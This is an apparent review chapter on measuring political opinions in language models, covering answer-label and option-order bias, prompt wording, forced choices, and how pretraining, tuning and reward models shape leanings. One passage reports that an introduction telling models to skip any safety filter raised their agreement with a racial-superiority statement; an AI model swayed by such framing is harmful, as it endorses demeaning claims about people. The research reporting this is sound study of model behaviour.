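One study tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions covered topics such as sex, age, health insurance, marriage and income. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included pretrained models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-3, and tuned models, such as GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama 2.

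Census questions suit this purpose because about 3.2 million people's answers are on record, and those answers are split far more evenly on some questions than on others. Americans are almost evenly divided between male and female, for example, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that responds to the content of the questions should therefore spread its probability across both answers to the question about sex and concentrate it on "no" for the one about childbirth.

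With the options in the census's own order, each pretrained model had about the same normalised entropy on the questions about sex, insurance and childbirth. Entropy varied much more between models, rising by about the same amount with each doubling in the number of parameters. For the larger models it was often close to the maximum of 1. Taken at face value, this would mean that small models have firm opinions about the sex and childbearing of a person nobody has described to them, and that they lose these opinions as they grow.

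### The pull of the letter "A"

The small models looked sure because they mostly picked whichever answer had the label "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure this A-bias, for a question with k options, as

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where P("A") is the probability the model gives to the letter "A", averaged over different arrangements of the answers. A model that ignores the letters scores 0. One that always picks "A" on a yes/no question scores 0.5. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Tuned models had about as much of it as pretrained ones.

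Testing a model with only one option order can produce a strong but meaningless result. When GPT-2 is asked about sex with the answers in the census's order, it appears to represent a population with far too many people of one sex. Swapping the two answers reverses which sex is overrepresented.

The label "A" normally comes first, so the researchers also shuffled letters and positions separately, using 3,000 random arrangements per question. Letter and position each had a statistically significant effect on most questions. The effect of position shrank more as models grew, while the effect of the letter was common in models of all sizes.

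Models may favour "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When the label "B" was replaced with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to "I". Using labels that are about equally common in English, such as "R", "S" and "N", reduced the letter effect somewhat, but the models then favoured particular positions more, so changing the labels is not enough to remove the problem.

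### Averaging over the option orders

Their remedy was to ask each question with the answers in every possible order and average the probability of each answer. These averages make up the adjusted response. A question with six options has 720 orders. For questions with more options they stopped at 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at 50 because of the cost.

The invented models below answer a yes/no question in both orders. "Entropy within an order" is the average of the two normalised entropies.

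| Model | "Yes" when it is A | "Yes" when it is B | Adjusted "yes" | A-bias | Entropy within an order | Entropy of the adjusted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Firmly says yes | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Partly follows the label | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

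After this adjustment, the pretrained models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. The rise with size disappeared, which suggests that the label had caused it.

The adjustment alone can't show that a model is undecided. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so averaging always pushes a label-following model's entropy towards 1, as in the top row. In the unadjusted results, small pretrained models had low entropy within the census's order, like the label-following model, while the largest behaved more like the undecided model. Neither group showed a strong view of its own, but with a single option order, opinions would have appeared to weaken steadily with size.

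An adjusted entropy near 1 can also hide a real lean. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time in both option orders has an entropy of 0.97, which would look uniform on most charts. If it leaned the same way on fifty political questions, its opinions would still have a clear, though weak, direction.

This may reconcile the census results with evidence that some pretrained models answer consistently. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave pretrained models policy questions from a large US election survey, with "Support" and "Oppose" in both orders. For the pretrained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85% of the time. The pretrained Mistral Nemo always chose whichever option came first, so the researchers excluded it. A pretrained model's most common answer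 can thus be stable even when its probabilities are nearly even, but researchers have to test each model to find out.

### What tuning changed, and the limits of census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models' adjusted entropy varied much more from question to question, so tuning made the models respond more to content. But it did not generally bring their answers closer to those of real people. The researchers measured this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ. They chose it over the Wasserstein distance because most census options have no natural order.

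By this measure, the answers of both pretrained and tuned models were closer to an even split across the options than to the answers of the US population or of any state. Tuning clearly moved models towards the census only above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 matched the census most closely, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results did not depend much on the prompt. The researchers tried eight other versions on the models with public weights, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household and one formatted as an interview. They also had models fill in the whole questionnaire question by question, with their earlier answers kept in the prompt. A simple classifier could tell these simulated respondents from real ones with more than 90% accuracy for every model.

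However, most census questions ask for facts about a person, and the prompt describes no person. An even split is a reasonable answer to "What is this person's sex?", and the experiment does not show how a model would answer a question about abortion or taxes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. More recent tuned models do show political leanings that persist when the option order changes, as a later section discusses.

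To address the first limit, the researchers repeated the work on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, every model they tested was closer to an even split than to any American group or national population. OpenAI's models were too expensive to include in this part.

### Groups with evenly split answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared each model's similarity to every group with the entropy of that group's answers, and found a roughly linear relationship on the census and on the opinion surveys. The more evenly a group's answers were split, the more "aligned" the model appeared to be with that group, as expected of a model whose answers are spread almost uniformly across the options.

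This closely fits the previous section's findings on pretrained models. In the Pew polls, the most evenly spread answers come from low-income people among the income groups, moderates among the ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. The poorly matched groups also fit, since people over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

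The explanation also shows why size barely mattered. If the ranking of the groups depends mainly on the groups themselves, it should look much the same for a model with 350 million parameters as for one with 175 billion, and for income it did. This accounts for the income ranking without assuming that most of the internet's writers are poor. Differences between models on the census largely disappeared after adjustment, so they may come from the answer labels.

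Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options as a check, but one random order per question is a weaker control than averaging over all orders. Shuffling stops a preference for the letter "A" from always favouring the same end of the scale, but a small model would still put most of its probability on one arbitrary answer to each question, and would look as opinionated as before.

The entropy explanation works less well for large tuned models. On the Pew polls with the options in their original order, Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models did not follow the straight-line relationship between a group's entropy and its similarity to the model. These three had used the most computing power in pretraining of the models compared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that similarity reflects the groups' entropy for all the models and surveys they considered. They suggest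 that the apparent shift of tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could come from label and order effects.

That suggestion remains untested for the model that matters most, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, because the opinion survey runs left out OpenAI's models. This model is so certain of its answers that they aren't close to an even split in any single order. Averaging over orders could show whether its answers depended on the content of the options or on their labels, but this can't be inferred from the census results.

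### Option order in later models

Later studies confirm that order effects are large in small models, but disagree about which end of the list models favour. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured the effect on school science questions in a family of openly available models. All the models favoured the first option, but the effect was weaker in larger and in tuned models. Unlike opinion questions, these questions have correct answers, so larger models may favour the first option less simply because they know more.

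*QSTN* (2025) introduces a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models and summarises its authors' earlier tests of nine models. All nine favoured the option listed last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last instead of first. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B were more robust, but every model changed some of its answers when the researchers altered the prompt. Reversing the options, paraphrasing the question or adding typing errors disrupted answers more than removing the refusal option did.

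In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved the average answer of a tuned model with 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to a full step on a six-point scale. The shift again favoured later options. The direction of the order effect differs between studies, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction for it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* instead reversed the options for half of the sampled answers to each question.

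Labels and order therefore distort small models' answers more than large models' answers, which complicates research on size. The distortion can make small models look more opinionated if the researcher uses only one order, or more neutral if the researcher averages over several.

Debevc and colleagues show how option order can affect scores on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. It would look distinctly authoritarian even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

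They therefore asked each question in four arrangements, reversing the answers, the letters, both or neither. A model that chooses only by position or letter gets an average score at the exact centre, but one that agrees with every statement does not, because the questionnaire counts agreement as a political position.

The smallest model tested, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of the economic statements, compared with 61% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Yet its answers pointed left exactly as often as chance would predict. A score near the centre therefore needs careful interpretation, because this model gave strong answers that did not reflect any opinion.

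### Wording, language and instructions

The same study measured how much other features of the prompt change a tuned model's score. It tested each model in 300 set-ups, which included 14 languages. Four of the eight models were Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four were Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion.

Changing the language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. For comparison, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's economic score was −2.73 when it was not instructed to play a role. Slovenian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German, so the shifts did not follow a simple divide between widely and less widely used languages. The wording of the instruction and the format of the answer symbols also affected scores, though their importance varied between models.

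One introduction told the models to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter. When the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, this introduction raised their average agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it shows an extreme effect of wording rather than a typical one.

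Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature hardly changed total variation in the capable models. Less of that variation came from differences among answers to the same prompt, and more came from differences between prompts. A study that used a single prompt and no randomness would miss the variation between prompts.

Small changes in question wording can shift a model's score. Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question of each prompt, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Across ten such versions, GPT-3.5's scores on the Political Compass ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which are farther apart than the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did so for 14. Both models still scored in the libertarian-left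 quarter of the chart under every version.

Aldahoul and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, describing models' positions as essentially unaffected by the choice of verb in the instruction. They reworded the instruction to 43 models in several ways and compared the answers to 92 policy questions with those given under the original wording. For the 33 models that took a position often enough, agreement averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

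For a model that supports and opposes equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 92 answers change. The model's overall leaning could still be stable, but its individual answers should not be treated as fixed opinions. The 33 selected models also exclude those that most often declined to answer.

The rewordings so far were meant to be neutral. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, instead tested words that people with different politics tend to use. They gave ten tuned models pairs of questions that differed only in these loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

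All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Among the seven models with public weights, changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-text pairs. For the three closed models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed 20.9% of its multiple-choice answers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed at most 0.9%.

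Loaded terms aren't strict synonyms, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to a different description. Because the study compares models from different developers, it can't show whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. It does show that models from 2026 are still sensitive to it, and that two current models can differ greatly in how sensitive they are.

These studies suggest that most changes in wording affect a tuned model's exact score and individual answers more than its overall direction. Claims about the strength of a model's opinions are therefore less reliable than claims about their direction, because a model that stays on the left under every prompt may still appear twice as far left under one prompt as under another.

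### Forced choices and open answers

Most questionnaires for models also require the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Without such prompts, none of the ten models they tested gave usable answers to more than about three quarters of the statements, and four gave no usable answers.

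In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not have an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides, but only 6 refused outright. Forcing a choice therefore makes the model take a side where it would otherwise have given an even-handed reply. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side the model takes only when pushed is poor evidence of its values.

Compliance did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave a usable answer to 6.5% of statements, the 13-billion model to 45.2%, and the 70-billion model to a share in between. Stronger pressure to answer had uneven effects. The Llama 2 models complied when told to pick an option but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, and GPT-4 almost never did.

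The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model to write opinion pieces and similar texts, again instructing them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement.

A change of ideology would probably not be so one-sided. The pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, disagreeing in essays, or both. Such habits still affect the political score, because the questionnaire assigns a political direction to agreement. On the economic axis, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right.

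Newer evidence points to a moderate correspondence between multiple-choice and open-text answers. Among the seven open models in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Neither format was consistently more stable when the framing changed. Loaded terms had larger effects in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, while political assumptions built into the question had larger effects in open text for eight of the ten.

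When Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer before choosing an option, scores moved left and towards the libertarian end by about 0.7 points on each axis. With only 12 matched prompts per model, these shifts could be due to chance. When the Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shifts were larger, at 1.9 and 1.5 points on the two axes. The final choice matched the stance in the text 95% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time for the smallest Gemma model, so small models also introduce more error at this step.

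*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices, arguing that open answers would be impractical for a study with millions of responses and that earlier work found models leaning the same way on several different political tests. That agreement supports the finding about which way models lean, but if all the tests force a choice, it can't show whether the format affects the result.

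Fixed choices can also be better for predicting how people answer surveys. Ahnert and colleagues had models play human survey respondents, and the models matched people's real answers best overall when their output was restricted to valid options. Letting the models reason first did not consistently help. Researchers who want to know what chatbot users will read need written replies as well. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) recommends using both, after an analysis of 156,000 Political Compass responses from six models.

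### Checks on a claim about size and opinion strength

A finding that larger models hold stronger opinions has to rule out several simpler explanations:

1. **Labels and order.** Each question should appear in several option orders. The researcher should report the entropy within each order and the entropy of the adjusted response, and both should fall as models grow. If only the entropy within an order is low, the model is following labels.
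2. **Answers that ignore the question.** It helps to compute the score of an imaginary model that always picks the first option, always agrees or gives every option the same probability. A small model close to one of these has no measurable opinion, so the distance between it and a larger model is not a growth in strength.
3. **Wording.** The difference between sizes should be larger than the differences between paraphrases, languages and instructions for a single model. Loaded terms should appear in versions that favour each side.
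4. **Refusals and forced choices.** Rates of refusal and non-committal answers should appear next to the scores, because a forced choice may count a small model's confusion and a large model's balanced reply as opinions of the same kind. Tuned models should also answer in open text.
5. **The comparison group.** If the claim is that larger models resemble a particular group, the researcher should show how evenly that group's answers are split, and that the model matches the group better than an even split would.

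## Political leanings before and after instruction tuning

Chatbots usually score left of centre on political questionnaires. This leaning could come from the pretraining text, from the examples and ratings that developers used to tune the model, or from both. Comparing the same model before and after tuning should separate these sources, but pretrained models answer questionnaires so poorly that their scores are hard to interpret.

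### Partisan text and the political compass

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave 14 language models the Political Compass Test. For models that fill in gaps in a text, such as BERT, the researchers put each test statement before "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "oppose". The other models wrote replies, and a separate program judged whether each reply agreed with the statement.

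The models landed in all four quadrants of the chart. BERT and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models, perhaps because books made up more of their training text and the modern web tends to be more liberal than older books. On average, the models were 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis. Different sizes of ALBERT and of BART also had noticeably different positions. Feng and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up subtler biases, but they did not test this.

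The map is weak evidence about pretraining because the 14 models include ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Alpaca, which are instruction-tuned. A tendency to disagree could also explain part of the pattern, since a model that strongly disagrees with every statement scores as authoritarian.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers continued pretraining two models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on six collections of text. These came from news sites and Reddit forums, each divided into left, centre and right. Left-leaning text generally moved a model towards the left or the libertarian end, and right-leaning text moved it the other way. The most striking change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from +2.97 to −3.03 after training on text from left-wing Reddit forums.

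Most of the other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and the economic score by 0.90, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Röttger and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 further than this just by rewording the prompt, so an average shift of 0.6 is hard to distinguish from noise, unlike a six-point shift. Text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 mostly left the models further from the centre than earlier text did. Longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

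Partisan text can therefore move a model's leaning during pretraining. The experiment can't show how much of a chatbot's leaning arises this way, because the researchers chose the extra text for its politics, whereas ordinary pretraining text is mostly about other things.

### The same models before and after tuning

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social attitudes. Each statement appeared in its original form, a reworded form, and a reversed form that expressed the opposite political view. The 11 models gave 88,110 answers in total, since each form was introduced in ten ways and each prompt was run three times.

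The four pretrained models scored close to zero overall. The tuned models were further left in all three families, though the most left-leaning was only about halfway between the centre and the far left. GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 was clearly on the left. Size made little difference among the open tuned models.

The estimates for pretrained models were also much less certain. Faulborn and colleagues discarded answers that their classifier could not label with at least 90% confidence. This removed about a third of all the data, with many more answers removed from pretrained models than from tuned ones. The wording used to introduce a statement could also reverse a pretrained model's apparent side. The pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters looked moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond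 to the provided statement".

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found a similar contrast by giving every model 11 political tests, ten times each. The 24 tuned chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and −4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre, although the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. Five pretrained models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored very close to the centre, and on most tests their results were almost indistinguishable from random answers.

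| Quality of the answers in Rozado's study | 24 tuned models | 5 pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave no valid answer | 11% | 42% |
| Agreement between the classifying program and a human | 93% | 56% |
| Same agreement, corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Typical variation in scores between repeated tests | 6.7% | 18.3% |

When a reply was invalid, Rozado's software asked again, up to ten times. If each attempt independently had a 42% chance of failing, only about one question in 6,000 would go unanswered. The pretrained models could therefore complete the tests even if they often wrote nonsense. Rozado calls their results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

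### What a score near zero can mean

The formula that Faulborn and colleagues use helps explain why poor answers look like neutrality. For the statements on one side of politics, let A be the number of answers that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. Then

bias for that side = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

overall score = (bias for the right − bias for the left) / 2

The score runs from −1, for a model that always takes the left-wing side, to +1, for one that always takes the right-wing side. The hypothetical models below show how different kinds of answers can give the same score.

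| Invented model | Left-wing statements: agree / disagree / neutral | Right-wing statements: agree / disagree / neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 70% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 70% / 10% | −0.50 |
| Always neutral | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0 |
| Answers at random | 40% / 40% / 20% | 40% / 40% / 20% | 0 |
| Leans left on half the statements, random on the rest | 55% / 30% / 15% | 30% / 55% / 15% | −0.25 |

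The last model has a clear leaning whenever it responds to the meaning of a statement, but random answers halve its score. If tuning taught it to answer every question properly and gave it no new political views, its score would still double, from −0.25 to −0.50. A leftward shift after tuning could therefore mean that tuning added a leaning or that it revealed one from pretraining. Rozado raises the second possibility and says he can neither support nor reject it with his data.

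In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the pretrained OLMo model answered "no" to all 1,222 yes/no questions, and the tuned version did so 1,156 times. This is an extreme case of uninformative answers. The pretrained model would score as exactly centrist on any questionnaire that balanced left-wing and right-wing statements.

The same study also reports the average and spread of the probability of "yes" across the questions for several Llama models. The maximum spread is about 50 points, which a model would reach if it were certain of "yes" on half the questions and certain of "no" on the rest.

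| Llama model | Pretrained: average "yes" | Spread | Tuned: average "yes" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 57.8% | 23.3 | 44.4% | 38.0 |
| 70 billion | 55.2% | 9.0 | 50.4% | 41.0 |
| 405 billion | not tested | | 51.6% | 46.4 |

The tuned models answer much more decisively than the pretrained ones, and they become more decisive as they grow. Of the two pretrained models, the larger one stays closer to an even split on every question. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a study that compared a small pretrained model with a large tuned one could easily attribute to size an effect that comes mostly from tuning.

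### Other ways to place a pretrained model

Questionnaires are a poor test for a model that only continues text, so Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, added three measures based on free writing. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model judge the political leaning of their policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three, pretrained models leaned slightly left and tuned chatbots leaned further left. On the questionnaires, the pretrained models again scored near the centre.

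On the combined score, every pretrained model was less biased than the least biased of the 20 chatbots. Rozado warns that this could be an artefact, since incoherent writing makes a leaning harder to detect with any of these methods.

His ranking of chatbots also has a pattern that he does not discuss. In each family with public weights and several sizes, the larger models rank as more biased:

| Family of tuned models | Rank from least biased (1) to most biased (20) |
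|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 | 2 billion parameters: 1; 7 billion: 16 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion: 4; 13 billion: 9; 70 billion: 11 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion: 12; 70 billion: 14 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 3; Mixtral 8x7B: 7 |

The closed families show the opposite. Claude 3 Opus ranks 8th and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku 13th, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks 19th and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash 20th. The ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the order might change with other tests. Smaller models also write less coherently, which may make the leanings of small tuned models look weaker than they are, as it does for pretrained models.

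### Political content in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text itself in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the data behind three openly documented models and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. One of the three, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, also has public tuning data and public copies from each stage of training.

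| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Instruction examples | Tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
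| Preference pairs | Tuning OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the imbalance is much greater in the tuning data, mainly because it contains very little right-leaning text. From Dolma 3 to the instruction examples, the share of left-leaning documents falls by less than half, while the share of right-leaning documents falls to a sixth of its Dolma 3 level. The true imbalance may be greater still, because the labelling method missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test set of news articles.

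To measure the models' own positions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help voters find a party that shares their views. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in 72 versions. The pretrained OLMo 3 already favoured the same side as its tuned versions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. Its positions were weaker, and on two issues they did not differ significantly from zero. The pretrained Pythia, an older model with more parameters, had positions that did not differ significantly from zero on four issues.

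The models' positions on the eight issues correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 before tuning and 0.96 after instruction tuning. These correlations are limited evidence of a cause, because the four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show what would happen if someone changed the data.

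The OLMo results suggest that the direction of the political leaning is already present after pretraining, and that tuning makes it stronger or clearer. This evidence comes from one small model family, and the pattern doesn't hold for every pretrained model. In the comparison with Pew polls, pretrained models were slightly closer to very conservative Americans than to very liberal ones, although that result is probably due in large part to how evenly those groups' answers were split.

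### How tuning can add a leaning

A small amount of tuning text can change a model's politics. Rozado tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 short texts from left-leaning publications and authors, along with left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written to political questions, and tuned a second version on a similar right-leaning collection. Each collection held about 7 million tokens, compared with the billions or trillions used in pretraining. Both versions moved to the intended side of the political tests. The shifts were probably larger than most of those that Feng and colleagues obtained from extra pretraining because Rozado's texts included examples of the kind of answer needed on the tests.

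Developers rarely set out to do this, so researchers have looked for ways that ordinary tuning might add a leaning by accident.

If most of the people who rate a model's responses prefer one side's answers, the model learns to give them. Liu and colleagues showed that tuned models can favour a majority view by more than its share of the tuning data. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong the raters' preference might be. In the study, 7,434 people rated AI responses on 20 contested American issues. They liked a balanced response less than one that argued only for their own side, but the loss in approval was under 10% on average. A group of raters who mostly shared one view would therefore push the model slightly but steadily towards it. The study did not test this directly, which would require tuning copies of one model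 on ratings from people of different parties.

Developers give raters written guidelines on what a good response looks like, and these can have political effects without mentioning politics. Rozado hypothesizes that a model might extend general cultural norms to political questions. He says his results don't show that companies insert political views on purpose. He also considers whether other chatbots acquired ChatGPT's leaning because their developers tuned them on its output, but doubts that this could explain the leaning of every chatbot he tested.

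Guidelines can also keep a model from taking sides. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 gave no valid answer 33% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Instant 31%, mostly because they said they had no political preferences. A model that only imitates internet text would be unlikely to respond that way.

Evidence on a different trait, a preference for harmless options, suggests that what the preference data compares matters more than the training method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked this preference through the training of two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. In the chat model, it was flat through pretraining and instruction tuning, then jumped when developers trained the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The reasoning model went through the same stages but never developed the preference. Its pairs compared good and bad reasoning,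 not ways an assistant might behave, as the chat model's did. Political leaning may not follow the same course, and in the smaller OLMo 3 its direction was already present after pretraining.

### Reward models and truthfulness

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model supplies the reward. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, so it can carry over a leaning of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama differed in their values from those built from Google's Gemma, even when both were trained on the same preference data. The study looked at values in general, not politics. It shows that what one model learned in pretraining can shape the reward that another model receives during tuning, so the two stages are not fully separate.

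In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political bias. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. A reward model leans left if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

Three publicly available reward models all leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. However, their developers trained them on different data, so the difference may not come from size. For a cleaner comparison, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They started from three sizes of the pretrained Pythia model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets covering common misconceptions, claims about Wikipedia entries,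 school science questions and simple facts about the world.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap usually grew with model size. All three Pythia models were trained on the same kind of text, so this is better evidence about the effect of size than most comparisons between chatbots. However, it covers only three sizes and only shows how reward models score statements.

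The researchers tried to rule out two simple explanations for the bias. They searched the datasets for political content, found it in about 2% of one and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words, in case false statements and right-leaning ones shared a stylistic feature, such as more negations. That model showed a similar bias on the dataset of simple facts, but no clearly similar bias on the other three.

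The results vary too much by topic to support the explanation that left-leaning statements are more often true. Both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes, while the left-leaning ones did best on climate, energy and labour unions. Only some of these questions are factual, and the pretrained models may have learned to associate certain political positions with scientific language from their training text. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

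### How people perceive the slant

Tests like these assume that researchers can identify the political side of an answer, but Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgements. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

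The slant depended on the topic. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The models were less uniform on the other 12.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the models' answers became more ambivalent, people perceived them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Since the instruction changed only the prompt, a good part of the perceived slant must come from how a model answers by default, which developers can change without retraining it.

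Tone and emphasis can make an answer seem partisan even if it takes no side, so perceived slant is different from a position on a questionnaire. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the three researchers say they measured how users perceive the models' default answers, not what the companies intended.

Stray and colleagues criticise the measure for other reasons. A refusal has no slant but satisfies nobody, so they define a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible. They took their prompts from real Reddit posts. By default, the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models earned more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did not. On a few issues, most models' default answers earned more approval from the conservative side. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph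 came closest to equal approval, with an average gap of under 5%.

Developers tuned all these models in the ordinary way, and Grok's different result suggests that a left lean is not inevitable in a large tuned model. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also finds that closed models score as more culturally progressive than open-weight models. The two groups may differ in size as well as in tuning, so this comparison doesn't show which one causes the difference.

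### Developers' own tests of neutrality

In July 2025 the White House required government contractors' AI to be "ideologically neutral", and Stray and colleagues say developers responded by tuning their models against neutrality tests. OpenAI's test scores single responses for five kinds of biased writing. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against the same policy, and checks whether the model treats them alike.

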